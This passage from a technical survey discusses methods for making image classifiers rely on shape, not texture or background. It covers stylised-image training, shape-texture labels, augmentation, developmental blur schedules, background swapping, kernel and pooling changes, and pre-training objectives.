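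Some of the gain in accuracy may come from longer training. After the initial ImageNet training, the fine-tuned network trained for 45 epochs on the combined set, which is twice the size of ImageNet, and then for another 60 on ImageNet.

Geirhos and colleagues also compared the network trained only on stylised images with the standard one under noise, low contrast, filtering and several other distortions, none of which appeared in training. The stylised network did better on almost all of them but worse on blur, possibly because paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network had learned to rely on sharp edges. Training on stylised images alone is therefore a poor choice for a team whose cameras often produce blurred images. Whether the robustness comes from shape or just from more varied training images is a separate question.

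### Labelling both shape and texture

Models need texture to distinguish some classes. A lemon and an orange have similar outlines, and a fur coat could be a poncho judging from its shape alone. Li, Yu and colleagues therefore kept the texture informative and added a label for it in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020).

Their method picks two training images at random and uses AdaIN to combine the shape of one with the texture of the other. For a chimpanzee with the surface of a lemon, the label is

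label = 0.8 × chimpanzee + 0.2 × lemon.

The network has to assign some probability to each, so it cannot do well by ignoring either cue. The style transfer is also weaker than in Stylized-ImageNet, going only halfway from the original filter maps to the adjusted ones. New combinations appear throughout training, alongside the ordinary photographs.

The conflict images pass through their own batch normalisation, the step that rescales a network's activations using averages over the current batch. Sharing these averages between conflict and ordinary images could distort the ones the network needs for ordinary photographs. At test time, the network uses only the averages from ordinary images.

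The method raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 76.9% for ResNet-50, and from 78.6% to 79.8% for the much deeper ResNet-152. Because the method doubles the number of images per epoch, Li and colleagues also trained standard networks for twice as long. This did not improve ResNet-50 but raised ResNet-152 to 79.1%, so longer training could account for 0.5 points of ResNet-152's 1.2-point gain.

The choice of labels matters. ResNet-50 reached 76.2% when trained on the same conflict images with only shape labels, slightly below standard training. On sketches, the standard network scored 23.8%, compared with 27.9% using shape labels and 28.4% using both labels. On photographs of materials, shape labels lowered accuracy from 74.6% to 73.3%, while using both labels raised it to 75.8%.

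For ResNet-50, the comparison with other methods was:

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Average corruption error | Accuracy on stylised images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.4% | 75.0 | 7.4% | 17.1% |
| Stylised images only | 60.2% | 77.3 | 56.2% | 5.6% |
| Shape and texture labels | 76.9% | 67.5 | 17.4% | 27.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 53.6 | 21.2% | 18.8% |

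The attack changes each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's loss. Labelling both cues is the only method that improves every column. DeepAugment and AugMix apply many random distortions and have no special connection to shape, but they reduce corruption error much further. They are the better choice here if robustness to damaged images is the only goal.

### Crops, colour, blur and noise

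Random cropping, a standard step in training, favours texture. To add variety, most ImageNet recipes cut a random region covering 8% to 100% of each photograph and enlarge it to full size. A small crop of a cow may show only hide, so the network has to recognise the cow from its texture.

Hermann and colleagues compared training on random crops of photographs with training on centre crops. Centre crops raised the shape-bias scores of four networks by about 5 to 9 points, but lowered their ImageNet accuracy by 3 to 9 points. ResNet-50's score, for example, rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, while its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. A compromise is to keep random crops but set a larger minimum crop size.

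They also tested simple changes to the images' appearance, applying each to a random half of the images. On its own, Gaussian noise raised ResNet-50's score the most, to 30.7%, followed by colour distortion (25.8%) and blur (25.2%). Rotating the images had no effect. Sobel filtering, which leaves mainly edges, raised the score to 24.8%, but mostly because the network became worse at naming textures. Texture answers fell from 48.4% to 38.9% of the conflict images, while shape answers rose only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

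The effects added up when the researchers combined the changes:

| Changes, added one at a time | Shape-bias score | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy | Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
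| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Changes to 75% of images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as many epochs | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Here the network did get better at naming shapes. Its shape answers more than tripled, and it named one of the two cues on about 60% of images at both ends of the table.

Most of the practical benefit comes from the early steps. Colour distortion and blur together improved accuracy on sketches by 6.6 points without lowering ordinary accuracy. The last two steps raised the shape-bias score by another 13.5 points, but they lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.4 points and did not improve accuracy on sketches, so adding them to raise the score would have made the network worse.

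### Images that become clearer during training

Newborn babies see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, and their vision takes years to mature. Lu and colleagues imitate this with a *developmental visual diet*. Training starts with heavily degraded images, which gradually become clearer as the network's simulated age rises from birth to 25 years. The researchers fitted curves to published measurements of human vision and used them to set three edits:

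- **Acuity:** blur the image. The width of the blur is σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100x), where *w* is the image width in pixels and *x* is the acuity at that age, written as a fraction such as 20/600. For a 224-pixel image, this is about 9 pixels at 20/600 and 0.3 pixels at normal adult acuity of 20/20.
- **Contrast:** split the image into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and delete those that are too weak for a viewer of that age to see.
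- **Colour:** mix the image with a greyscale copy. At a colour sensitivity of 30%, the result is 30% colour image and 70% greyscale.

The contrast edit deletes every wave whose strength is below

T = P · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1).

*P* is the strength of the strongest wave in the image, *C* is contrast sensitivity as a fraction of its adult maximum, and *t* is the simulated age in months. *β* sets how high the threshold starts, and *λ* sets how quickly it falls. For example, with *β* = 0.0001, *λ* = 100, *C* = 0.5 and an age of 200 months, the edit deletes waves with less than 0.0025% of the strength of the strongest one. Even this low threshold can remove fine detail, which is usually very weak in photographs compared with the coarse layout.

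Another setting controls how many months pass in each epoch, and therefore how long the network trains on poor images. Lu and colleagues tried up to 48 combinations of settings on a small data set and picked one that favoured accuracy, one that favoured shape and one that balanced the two. Of the 300 training epochs, the simulated 25 years take 75 in the accuracy version, 150 in the balanced version and all 300 in the shape version.

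They then trained ResNet-50 with these settings on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. The standard network had a shape-bias score of 0.34 and an accuracy of 62.99%. The accuracy-favouring version scored 0.70 with an accuracy of 65.03%. The balanced version scored 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the shape-favouring version scored 0.90. Like the others, the standard network trained with random blur, greyscale and brightness changes and without very small crops, so simple augmentation does not explain the difference.

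The researchers chose the settings using cue-conflict scores, so the scores on the small data set are somewhat inflated. They kept the same settings for ecoset and ImageNet and got similar results, but they also used the same cue-conflict images.

#### What produces the effect

Lu and colleagues trained balanced versions with every combination of the three edits (acuity, colour and contrast) to find out which mattered. All three together scored 0.85, contrast alone 0.73, acuity with colour 0.44, and acuity alone 0.41. Their methods section describes contrast alone as matching the full schedule, but its score is clearly lower.

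The small effect of blur is surprising, because earlier work on infant-like training focused on it. Lu and colleagues suggest that the contrast edit keeps strong, coarse patterns, which show an object's layout, and removes weak ones, which look more like texture. Blur removes fine patterns whatever their strength, including sharp contours.

Each combination had only one training run. The standard network's score varied enough between analyses that the score of 0.41 for acuity alone may not be an improvement. The effect of contrast is too large to dismiss as such variation.

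The order of the images matters too. A control network received the same range of degradations in random order instead of from poor to clear. After about 20 simulated months, the network trained from poor to clear images had a consistently higher shape-bias score, averaged over three runs. Gradient starvation may explain this, with shape as the cue that the network learns first.

In Park and colleagues' photograph experiments, the benefit of a good start mostly disappeared, but natural textures are less reliable than the artificial ones they used. Fine-tuning on data with a strong enough shortcut might still undo the schedule's effect.

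#### Hidden shapes

Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench to test whether the networks recognise whole shapes. Its 6,874 pictures show scenes, such as a city or a forest, arranged so that the whole layout forms one of 16 shapes, such as a bird or a teapot. *Shape recall* is the percentage of pictures for which the network names the hidden shape, and *scene recall* is the percentage for which it names the scene.

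| Model | Shape recall |
|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 8.71% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | 14.32% |
| GPT-4o | 15.17% |
| ResNet-50, accuracy-favouring schedule | 16.43% |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | 17.13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.24% |
| ResNet-50, shape-favouring schedule on ImageNet | 36.21% |

The network trained on stylised images did only a little better than the standard one, even though such networks have some of the highest shape-bias scores. The shape-favouring schedule quadrupled shape recall and reduced scene recall to 20.07%, compared with about 60% for most other models, but the network trained with it still missed nearly two-thirds of the shapes. The test suits this kind of training, because a hidden shape usually stands out more when the picture is blurred.

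The comparison with GPT-4o and Gemini is weaker evidence. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly asked these models to find the shape, but the prompt they print asks only for the best of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. A scene label is a reasonable answer to that prompt when the picture shows a forest that forms a bird. Both models are also well behind current models.

#### Damaged images and attacks

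The balanced network was more accurate than the standard one on all 16 kinds of image damage tested. At high severity, it was about twice as accurate under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate with problems such as heavy compression and missing pixels. Unlike stylisation, the schedule helps with blur, but its training includes blur.

Under the strongest version of each adversarial attack, accuracy rose from 17% to 40%, from 13% to 32% and from 11% to 39%. These attacks were mild. The third could change each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Networks with adversarial training resisted such attacks better, but they took 4.62 times as long to train and did worse on most natural kinds of damage.

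The results for damage and attacks are averages over three runs of the balanced version. The comparisons between the three versions, between data sets and between architectures mostly use one run each. The score rose in all nine architectures tested, so the main finding does not depend on any single run, but the exact ranking of the versions is less certain.

### Swapping and generating backgrounds

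If the shortcut is the background, a team can cut out the objects and put them somewhere else. The obstacle used to be the work of outlining every object. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, reduce it to marking a few hundred images roughly:

1. Divide each of these images into a 16 × 16 grid and mark the squares that contain the object.
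2. Train a small network on these grids to find the object in all the other images.
3. Cut out the objects and fill the holes with an image-completion network, which gives a set of empty backgrounds.
4. During training, paste each object onto a random background after changing its size, position and angle.

For Waterbirds, step 1 took 287 images. The researchers trained networks on this data set twice, once with the few birds that appear on the "wrong" background and once without them. In the second case, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so nothing in the data shows that the background can mislead. Worst-group accuracy was:

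| Training | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Standard with heavy augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced data | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Earlier method with exact outlines of all birds | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | over 92% | 92.2% |

Retraining the last layer works well if there are exceptions to learn from, but fails without them. Probably the greatest advantage of swapping is that it creates its own exceptions, so a team that has only photographs of cows on grass can still use it.

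The result is weaker evidence about real photographs, because Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds and the method makes its training images the same way. Roder and Schweighofer also tested two sets of computer-generated pictures. On one with four types of vehicle, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. On one with four breeds of dog, the gain ranged from none in the easiest condition to 38 points in another, from 34.5% to 72.5%. In that second condition, CLIP reached 90.3% without any training on the task, so a team should check whether an existing model is already accurate enough. On Waterbirds, however, CLIP reached only 31.5%.

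Outlines can be rough if they are too large rather than too small. Accuracy fell only slightly when the marked squares included some background, but it fell sharply when they missed parts of the bird. The missed parts stay in the "empty" background and end up in pictures of the other class. The quality of the filling matters much less. Filling the hole with the image's average colour gave a worst-group accuracy only about two points lower than using the image-completion network.

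The heavy augmentation in the table consists of colour changes and two ways of mixing images. It more than halved worst-group accuracy when there were no exceptions, and it also did harm on the other data sets. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that it strengthens reliance on the background. They did not test its parts separately, so colour distortion may not be the cause. Even so, an edit that weakens texture also needs to be tested on backgrounds.

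Recombining the cut-outs takes little time once they exist. *ForAug* (2025) recombines them while loading the data, which lengthened each training step of a vision transformer by about 1%, from 528 to 534 milliseconds. The paper reports that almost all of its models focused more on the object and that accuracy improved on several smaller data sets.

Pasted objects can look out of place, such as a cow that floats above a lake or is lit from the wrong side. A generative model can instead create a new scene around the object. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) does this with FLUX.1-Fill, a model that fills in missing parts of an image according to a written prompt. It makes four versions of each Waterbirds image, with an ocean, a misty lake, a rocky mountain or a forest floor as the background.

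Each bird then appears twice on water and twice on land, so in the new images the background is uncorrelated with the label. Keeping the originals would restore some of the correlation. In the Waterbirds training set, the background matches the bird in 95% of images. With one original for every four new versions, it would match in about 59%.

Generation also takes a lot of compute. Models of this type need dozens of steps for each image, and four versions of all of ImageNet would come to about five million images. Generation can create a new shortcut too. If a team generated backgrounds only for the rare combinations, such as waterbirds on land, faint traces of the generator would predict the label. The 2026 paper avoids this by using the same prompts for every class.

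### Choosing a method

| Situation | Try first | What it needs | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network follows texture, and ordinary accuracy must not fall | Colour distortion and blur, then larger crops | No extra data | Sketch accuracy stops rising while ordinary accuracy falls |
| Some classes differ mainly in texture | Shape and texture labels | Style transfer during training and separate batch normalisation | Accuracy falls on classes such as lemons and oranges |
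| The network will be the starting point for object detection | Stylised and ordinary images, then ordinary images alone | A stylised copy of the data and a long training run | The last stage removes most of the robustness |
| The whole outline matters, or images will often be blurred or noisy | Developmental schedule | Training from scratch and several settings to tune | Separate runs disagree, or hidden shapes stay hidden |
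| The background misleads | Background swapping | A few hundred roughly marked images | Parts of objects remain in the empty backgrounds |
| Pasted scenes are too unrealistic | Generated backgrounds | Object outlines and a lot of computing time | The generator changes the object or adds another one |

Every trial needs a comparison with a standard network trained for the same amount of time, preferably with three runs of each. The team should choose its settings on one set of images and report results on another.

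The texture edits are unsuitable when texture is the intended feature, as in a system that identifies stone or fabric. For the photographs of materials, Li and colleagues got the best result by labelling the conflict images only by texture, which raised accuracy from 74.6% to 79.2%.

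## Changing the architecture

A team can also change the network instead of the images, to make an object's overall shape easier to extract or its texture harder to extract. An architecture mostly affects how many layers a network must combine to use a cue, and rarely makes a cue impossible to use.

### How the components favour some cues

A convolutional layer slides a small filter, or *kernel*, across the image. A kernel usually covers 3 × 3 positions, so each output depends on only nine neighbouring inputs. A few of a zebra's stripes fit into a small window, so an early layer can detect them. The zebra's outline runs across the whole picture, and the network can represent it only after many layers have combined its pieces.

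*Max-pooling* keeps the strongest response in each small window and discards its exact position. Many CNNs also average each filter's map over the whole image before the final decision. The average is the same whether the strong responses to fur form the outline of a cat or are scattered across the image. The style table in style transfer discards layout in a similar way. Pooling reduces the information about layout but does not eliminate it, because a filter in a late layer can still respond to a whole head.

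A vision transformer uses *self-attention* instead. Each patch of the image produces three lists of numbers: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The new representation of patch *i* is a weighted average of all the values, with weights

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d),

where *d* is the length of the lists. The patch with the zebra's tail can therefore receive information from the patch with its head in the very first layer. But training sets the weights, and a transformer that can classify zebras from single patches has little reason to compare distant ones. Some transformers also limit the range. Swin, a widely used one, applies attention only within local windows.

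### Why a large receptive field may go unused

The *theoretical receptive field* of a unit is the region of the image that can affect it. It grows with every layer. In an example from *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021), three layers of 3 × 3 kernels give a field of 7 × 7 pixels. In deep networks the field is often larger than the image, but this doesn't guarantee that the last layers respond to whole objects.

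The pixels in this field have very unequal influence. Along one row, 27 paths lead from the seven pixels through the three layers to the unit. Seven of them start at the central pixel, and only one starts at each edge pixel. In two dimensions, the central pixel has 49 paths and each corner pixel has one. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measure a pixel's influence by how much the unit's output changes when the pixel changes slightly. They proved that this influence approaches a bell curve around the centre as layers are added, and they call the region where it is non-negligible the *effective receptive field*.

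For *n* layers of *k* × *k* kernels with equal weights, the standard deviation of the bell curve is

√(n(k² − 1) / 12).

The effective field thus grows with the square root of depth, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to depth. Kernel size affects the effective field much more than depth does. Fifteen layers of 3 × 3 kernels and a single layer with a 31 × 31 kernel both have a theoretical field of 31 × 31 pixels, but their effective fields have standard deviations of about 3.2 and 8.9 pixels, respectively.

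The formula leaves out nonlinear units and trained weights, so it roughly describes the field at the start of training. Luo and colleagues also trained a network to label the parts of street scenes. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, and its effective field grew from about 100 pixels before training to about 150 after. Training can therefore widen the field, but how far presumably depends on whether a wider field helps with the task. BagNets classify ImageNet photographs fairly well from small patches alone, so a wider field may not help much on ImageNet.

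### Large kernels

*Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced RepLKNet, a CNN with kernels up to 31 pixels wide. Kernels this large would normally require a lot of computation. RepLKNet reduces it by using *depth-wise* convolution, in which each filter works on one channel (one map of responses) instead of all of them. As a result, going from 3 × 3 kernels to the largest ones added only 18.6% to the computation and 10.4% to the number of weights.

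Two further changes made the large kernels trainable. One is a shortcut connection, which carries a layer's input past the layer unchanged, preserving fine detail. In MobileNet V2, a small CNN, 13 × 13 kernels raised accuracy from 71.8% to 72.5% with these connections but lowered it from 68.7% to 54.0% without them. The other is a small kernel that trains alongside each large one. After training, the researchers add its weights to the centre of the large kernel, so the small kernel adds no computation when the model is used.

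The effective receptive field grew as intended. On images 1,024 pixels wide, half of the measured influence on a central unit came from a rectangle covering 3.2% of the image in ResNet-101, 3.9% in the deeper ResNet-152 and 43.2% in RepLKNet. However, 3.2% of such an image is a square about 183 pixels wide, which would cover most of an ordinary 224-pixel input, so the difference probably matters less at that size than the percentages suggest.

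On the cue-conflict images, RepLKNet scored higher on shape bias than Swin, which has a similar overall layout. A version of RepLKNet with 3 × 3 kernels scored about the same as ResNet-152. Ding and colleagues conclude that shape bias depends more on the effective receptive field than on attention itself.

The small-kernel version is a good control because it differs from the large one in little except kernel size, though the two may also differ in training length. The paper describes 120 epochs for the small-kernel version and 300 for the main model, and longer training raised the shape-bias score in the augmentation experiments on ResNet-50. The researchers also plot the scores without cue accuracy, so the rise could partly reflect worse recognition of textures.

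Shape bias evidently depends on more than kernel size. *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024) compares RepLKNet with a successor, UniRepLKNet, both trained on the larger ImageNet-22K collection. Both have large kernels, but UniRepLKNet made 20% more of its decisions by shape.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to whether large kernels are worthwhile. Enlarging kernels from 13 to 31 pixels raised ImageNet accuracy only from 83.02% to 83.07%, but it raised the score for outlining objects in ADE20K scenes from 48.35 to 49.17, probably because that task needs more context.

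### Keeping only the strongest activations

*Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a *Top-K* layer inspired by the visual cortex, where only a few neurons respond strongly to any one image. The layer ranks the responses in each channel by absolute size, keeps the strongest and sets the rest to zero. For example, keeping 20% of a 14 × 14 channel leaves 39 of its 196 responses.

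This should favour shape if the strong responses mark distinctive parts of an object and the weak ones carry most of its texture. To check, the researchers generated images that matched a network's internal statistics with and without the strongest responses. Without those responses, the images lost much of their structure and showed mostly texture.

They then inserted Top-K layers into AlexNet and VGG-16 without retraining either. When the layers kept 10% or 20% of activations, the shape-bias scores matched or exceeded those of the best vision transformers in the comparison. This is weak evidence of better shape recognition, because deleting most of a trained network's activations could easily damage its texture recognition. The results also varied widely between categories, and the plot by category shows only the better network for each.

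The experiments with training are more convincing. The researchers trained ResNet-18 three times on each of two ten-class subsets of ImageNet, with and without a Top-K layer that kept the largest 20% of activations. They tested it on ordinary photographs and on stylised copies whose texture came from an unrelated image.

| Network | Subset 1, ordinary | Subset 1, stylised | Subset 2, ordinary | Subset 2, stylised |
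|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.8% | 49.3% | 81.3% | 52.4% |
| Top-K | 89.4% | 55.4% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| Top-K, values averaged | 84.9% | 56.8% | 75.5% | 53.1% |

Accuracy rose on both kinds of image. In the last row, the layer replaced all the surviving values in a channel with their average, which left little information except their positions. The network still did at least as well as the standard one on stylised images. Li and colleagues infer that the positions of strong responses carry much of the information about shape.

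The gains might not hold for all of ImageNet, because distinguishing only ten classes is easy and these classes had visually distinctive shapes. This kind of sparsity also did little or nothing for networks in the visual-anagram tests.

### Dilated max-pooling

In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) changed one setting in a trained ResNeXt-50, the dilation of its max-pooling, because retraining a network takes a lot of computation. *Dilation* spreads out the positions that a window samples. With a dilation of 2, a 3 × 3 pooling window samples every second position and so spans 5 × 5. Pooling has no weights, so all the convolutional filters can stay as they are. The researchers trained only the final classification layer on each new data set.

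They also proposed a measure to predict where this would help. It compares the brightness of each image with that of a smoothed copy, which keeps strong edges but loses fine detail. A value near 1 means the smoothing changed little, so the image contains little texture. The last column of the table shows an earlier, more compute-intensive method, which trains a network on ImageNet with a dilation of 3 in its 3 × 3 convolutions.

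| Data set | Similarity after smoothing | Standard | Dilated pooling | Dilated convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.999 | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 0.810 | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 0.709 | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Sawada and colleagues recommend dilated pooling when the similarity is above 0.8. Four of the data sets meet this condition, but accuracy rose on two and fell on two, with an average change of almost zero. It fell on the sketches, which have the least texture. The similarity is a better predictor of how much dilated convolution helps, and a team with sketches or silhouettes would do better to start from the dilated convolution network.

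The researchers attribute the 12.8-point loss on dog breeds to the model relying less on texture. The loss could equally come from giving the frozen filters inputs unlike those they were trained on. The paper has no cue-conflict test, so neither explanation has direct support.

### A front end modelled on the visual cortex

VOneNets replace the start of a CNN with a fixed model of V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes the standard version, which begins with Gabor filters that respond to stripes of a particular width and direction. The designers drew the filters' settings at random from measurements of real neurons, and training does not change them. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which are sensitive to the exact position of a stripe, and the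 rest imitate complex cells, which are less sensitive to position. Random noise then varies the responses, as it does in neurons. The rest of the network is an ordinary CNN, trained as usual.

Keeping the first stage fixed prevents the network from learning filters for fine pixel patterns that happen to predict the label. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports that this makes networks much more resistant to adversarial attacks. It also reports that removing the filters for the finest stripes made the network more robust to blur but less robust to attacks.

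These tests measure robustness and give little indication of whether a VOneNet relies more on shape than on texture. A Gabor filter detects short contours well, but it also detects textures such as zebra stripes and fur. Versions of the front end also differ. The 2024 paper on pre-cortical vision used finer sampling and removed the noise for small images. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that a front end merely resembling V1 is not enough. A team should therefore test the exact version it plans to use.

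### Masking the background

If the background is the shortcut, the most direct remedy is to hide it. A team can blank out the background pixels before the image enters the network, or let the network process the whole image and discard the background positions later.

Late masking lets through more background information than early masking because each position's features have already taken in information from their surroundings. The features at a cow's feet, for example, may already include the grass. Early masking prevents this but requires finding the object first. A mask that cuts off the cow's legs removes part of the intended feature, and the mask's outline can carry information about the label, as the rectangles in ImageNet-9 did. Neither early nor late masking helps with a shortcut on the object itself, such as its texture.

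Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, use masks differently. The name refers to the fovea, the small central part of the retina with the sharpest vision. A small network takes a camera image and a written instruction and marks the regions that matter, such as the robot's gripper and the mug it has to pick up. The masks are needed only while the robot's control model is fine-tuning. The model still receives the full image, and its architecture does not change, so this is really a change to the objective:

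loss = action loss + λ × mismatch between attention and mask.

The mismatch is the squared difference between each image part's share of attention and the share the mask assigns to it. The two parts of the loss pulled the weights in opposite directions at 11,152 of 20,000 steps. Each time, the researchers removed the conflicting component of the attention gradient. Training became unstable without this correction.

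The method raised the robot control model π₀.₅'s average success over eight simulated tasks from 41% to 71% when irrelevant objects were added to the scene, and from 83% to 88% without them. On a physical robot, average success over five tasks rose from 27% to 53% with similar distractions, including an open cabinet door. Success rose on all five tasks, each of which had 30 trials per condition.

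The overlap between the model's attention and human-drawn masks also rose, from 0.16 to 0.92 in the altered simulations. This is weaker evidence than the success rates because the method trains attention to match such masks, and the model can attend to the mug while its action still depends on something else. The success rates don't have this problem, but they come mostly from tests with loose objects that were absent from training. A misleading cue on the mug itself would fall inside the mask. Sun and colleagues also note that people have to annotate the images used to train the mask network.

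### Separating the architecture from the training recipe

Vision transformers usually have higher shape-bias scores than older CNNs. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) measured accuracy separately on images without texture and on shuffled images without global shape. The CNNs relied more on texture, while the transformers were almost balanced. Attention may not be the cause, because comparisons of released models usually mix architecture with differences in training data, augmentation and number of epochs. For example, the CNNs and transformers in the tests by Kim and colleagues were trained with different augmentation, so the scores are comparable within each family but not between them.

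*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) removes much of this confusion by comparing ResNets with DeiT, a vision transformer that can be trained on ImageNet alone. It uses models of similar size and trains some ResNets with DeiT's recipe and others with the recipe that suited ResNets best, because a recipe developed for transformers could put a ResNet at a disadvantage.

When the ResNet was trained with the transformer's recipe, the two models were about equally resistant to adversarial attacks, according to the summary in *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025). Earlier claims that transformers resist attacks better had come from unequal training. DeiT still did much better on damaged images, difficult natural photographs and stylised images. The smaller DeiT model, with about 10 million weights, also did about as well as the much larger ResNet-50, or better.

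*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) gave every model the same 300-epoch DeiT recipe and about the same amount of computation, then changed the ResNet's building blocks. With depth-wise convolution, the ResNet matched DeiT's accuracy on ordinary images but was still clearly less robust. Three further changes made CNNs without any attention as robust as transformers, or more so: using larger kernels, removing some of the activation and normalisation layers, and cutting the input image into patches as a transformer does.

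These studies support the view that architecture affects robustness, but attention is not the only way to improve it. They provide less evidence about which cues the networks use. The most relevant measure is accuracy on stylised images, where texture is unhelpful, but a network can do well on these images by using local contours. The models are also small and several years old, and released models now differ far more in their training data than DeiT and ResNet did.

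### Kayyam's case that texture bias is architectural

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, makes the strong claim that purely feed-forward CNNs will stay biased towards texture however they are trained. Small receptive fields favour local patterns, and pooling discards the spatial relationships that define a shape. On this view, more data and augmentation can change a network's answers but not the underlying mechanism, so the bias returns when the data change.

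The supporting experiment is deliberately simple. Images of 28 × 28 pixels show either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at random sizes and positions. Shape and texture both predict the class perfectly. Kayyam trained four kinds of model on 5,000 images:

- a CNN
- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no convolution and no built-in notion of neighbouring pixels
- a vision transformer
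- a sparse CNN, which suppresses many of its activations

All four models used the same optimiser and were trained for ten epochs without augmentation, and the results are averages over ten runs. The 2,000 test images came in four versions: the usual pairing of shape and texture, the reversed pairing, texture without shape, and shape without texture.

Every model was almost perfect with the usual pairing. With the reversed pairing, accuracy by shape collapsed because the predictions followed texture. Consistent with this, the models did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The sparse CNN did considerably better than the ordinary one on reversed pairings and on shape alone, but not on textured versions of MNIST and of FashionMNIST, a similar set of small images of clothing. Kayyam accepts that suppressing local activations does not by itself create a representation of global shape.

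The sparse CNN shows that architecture can change which cue a model uses even when the training stays the same. Training might also change the cue, but Kayyam never varied the training data to break the link between texture and class. If the MLP also favoured texture, as the reported pattern implies, convolution cannot fully explain the preference for texture.

The images could also explain the result. A square 12 pixels wide covers 144 pixels and a circle of the same width covers about 113, so the shapes differ in only about 31 pixels, all near the square's corners, while the textures differ across the whole object. This makes texture the more available cue, and a larger or more distinctive shape might reverse the result. In the texture-only test, texture also fills the entire image, so the models see more of it than they did in training.

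One architecture can have very different preferences, which is evidence against Kayyam. Stylised training and the developmental diet each more than doubled ResNet-50's shape-bias score. Burgert and colleagues add that reliance varies by field: models for everyday photographs depend most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture, a pattern that a fixed preference for texture would not produce. Jiang and colleagues point out that even a network that classifies by texture may retain information about shape in its inner layers. Making better use of that information need not require a new architecture.

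The conference abstract *Position* argues for a narrower version of Kayyam's claim, that apparent shape bias usually comes from local fragments of contour, not from the relationships between parts. This version is harder to dismiss, because most of the evidence from retrained CNNs cannot rule it out. In the visual-anagram tests, which depend on the relationships between parts, stylised training barely helped, and all the highest scorers were transformers.

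But attention was not enough there either. The transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored only a little above ResNet-50 and far below SigLIP, which was trained on images and captions. The narrower claim could be tested fairly by training a CNN on SigLIP's data with SigLIP's objective and evaluating it on the same anagrams. A score near ResNet-50's would support Kayyam, while a score near SigLIP's would show that convolution is not the obstacle.

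## Changing the pre-training and the objective

SigLIP's large lead over the ImageNet-trained transformer in the visual-anagram tests probably comes mostly from *pre-training*, the long first stage of training on a large general collection. The two models were pre-trained on different images and with different *objectives*, the quantities that training is designed to improve. Training does little to teach a network a cue that does not improve its objective.

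### What each objective rewards

| Objective | What the network has to do | What it can leave unused |
|---|---|---|
| Label prediction | Give the right label | Everything except one cue that predicts the label |
| Contrastive learning | Match two altered copies of the same photograph | Cues that the alterations change, and cues it does not need to tell photographs apart |
| Masked-image reconstruction | Fill in hidden patches from the visible ones | Cues that do not help to predict the hidden pixels |
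| Image-text matching | Match each photograph to its caption | Whatever captions rarely mention |
| Image generation | Account for every pixel, given a label or caption | Little, except details that barely affect the loss |

In contrastive learning, write *s*ᵢⱼ for the similarity between the network's outputs for a copy of image *i* and a copy of image *j*. The usual loss for image *i* is

−log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ),

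where *τ* sets how strongly the closest competitors count. Two random crops of a cow photograph may both show mostly grass, so grass is a convenient way to match them. If one copy is grey, colour no longer helps. The choice of alterations therefore determines many of the cues that the network keeps.

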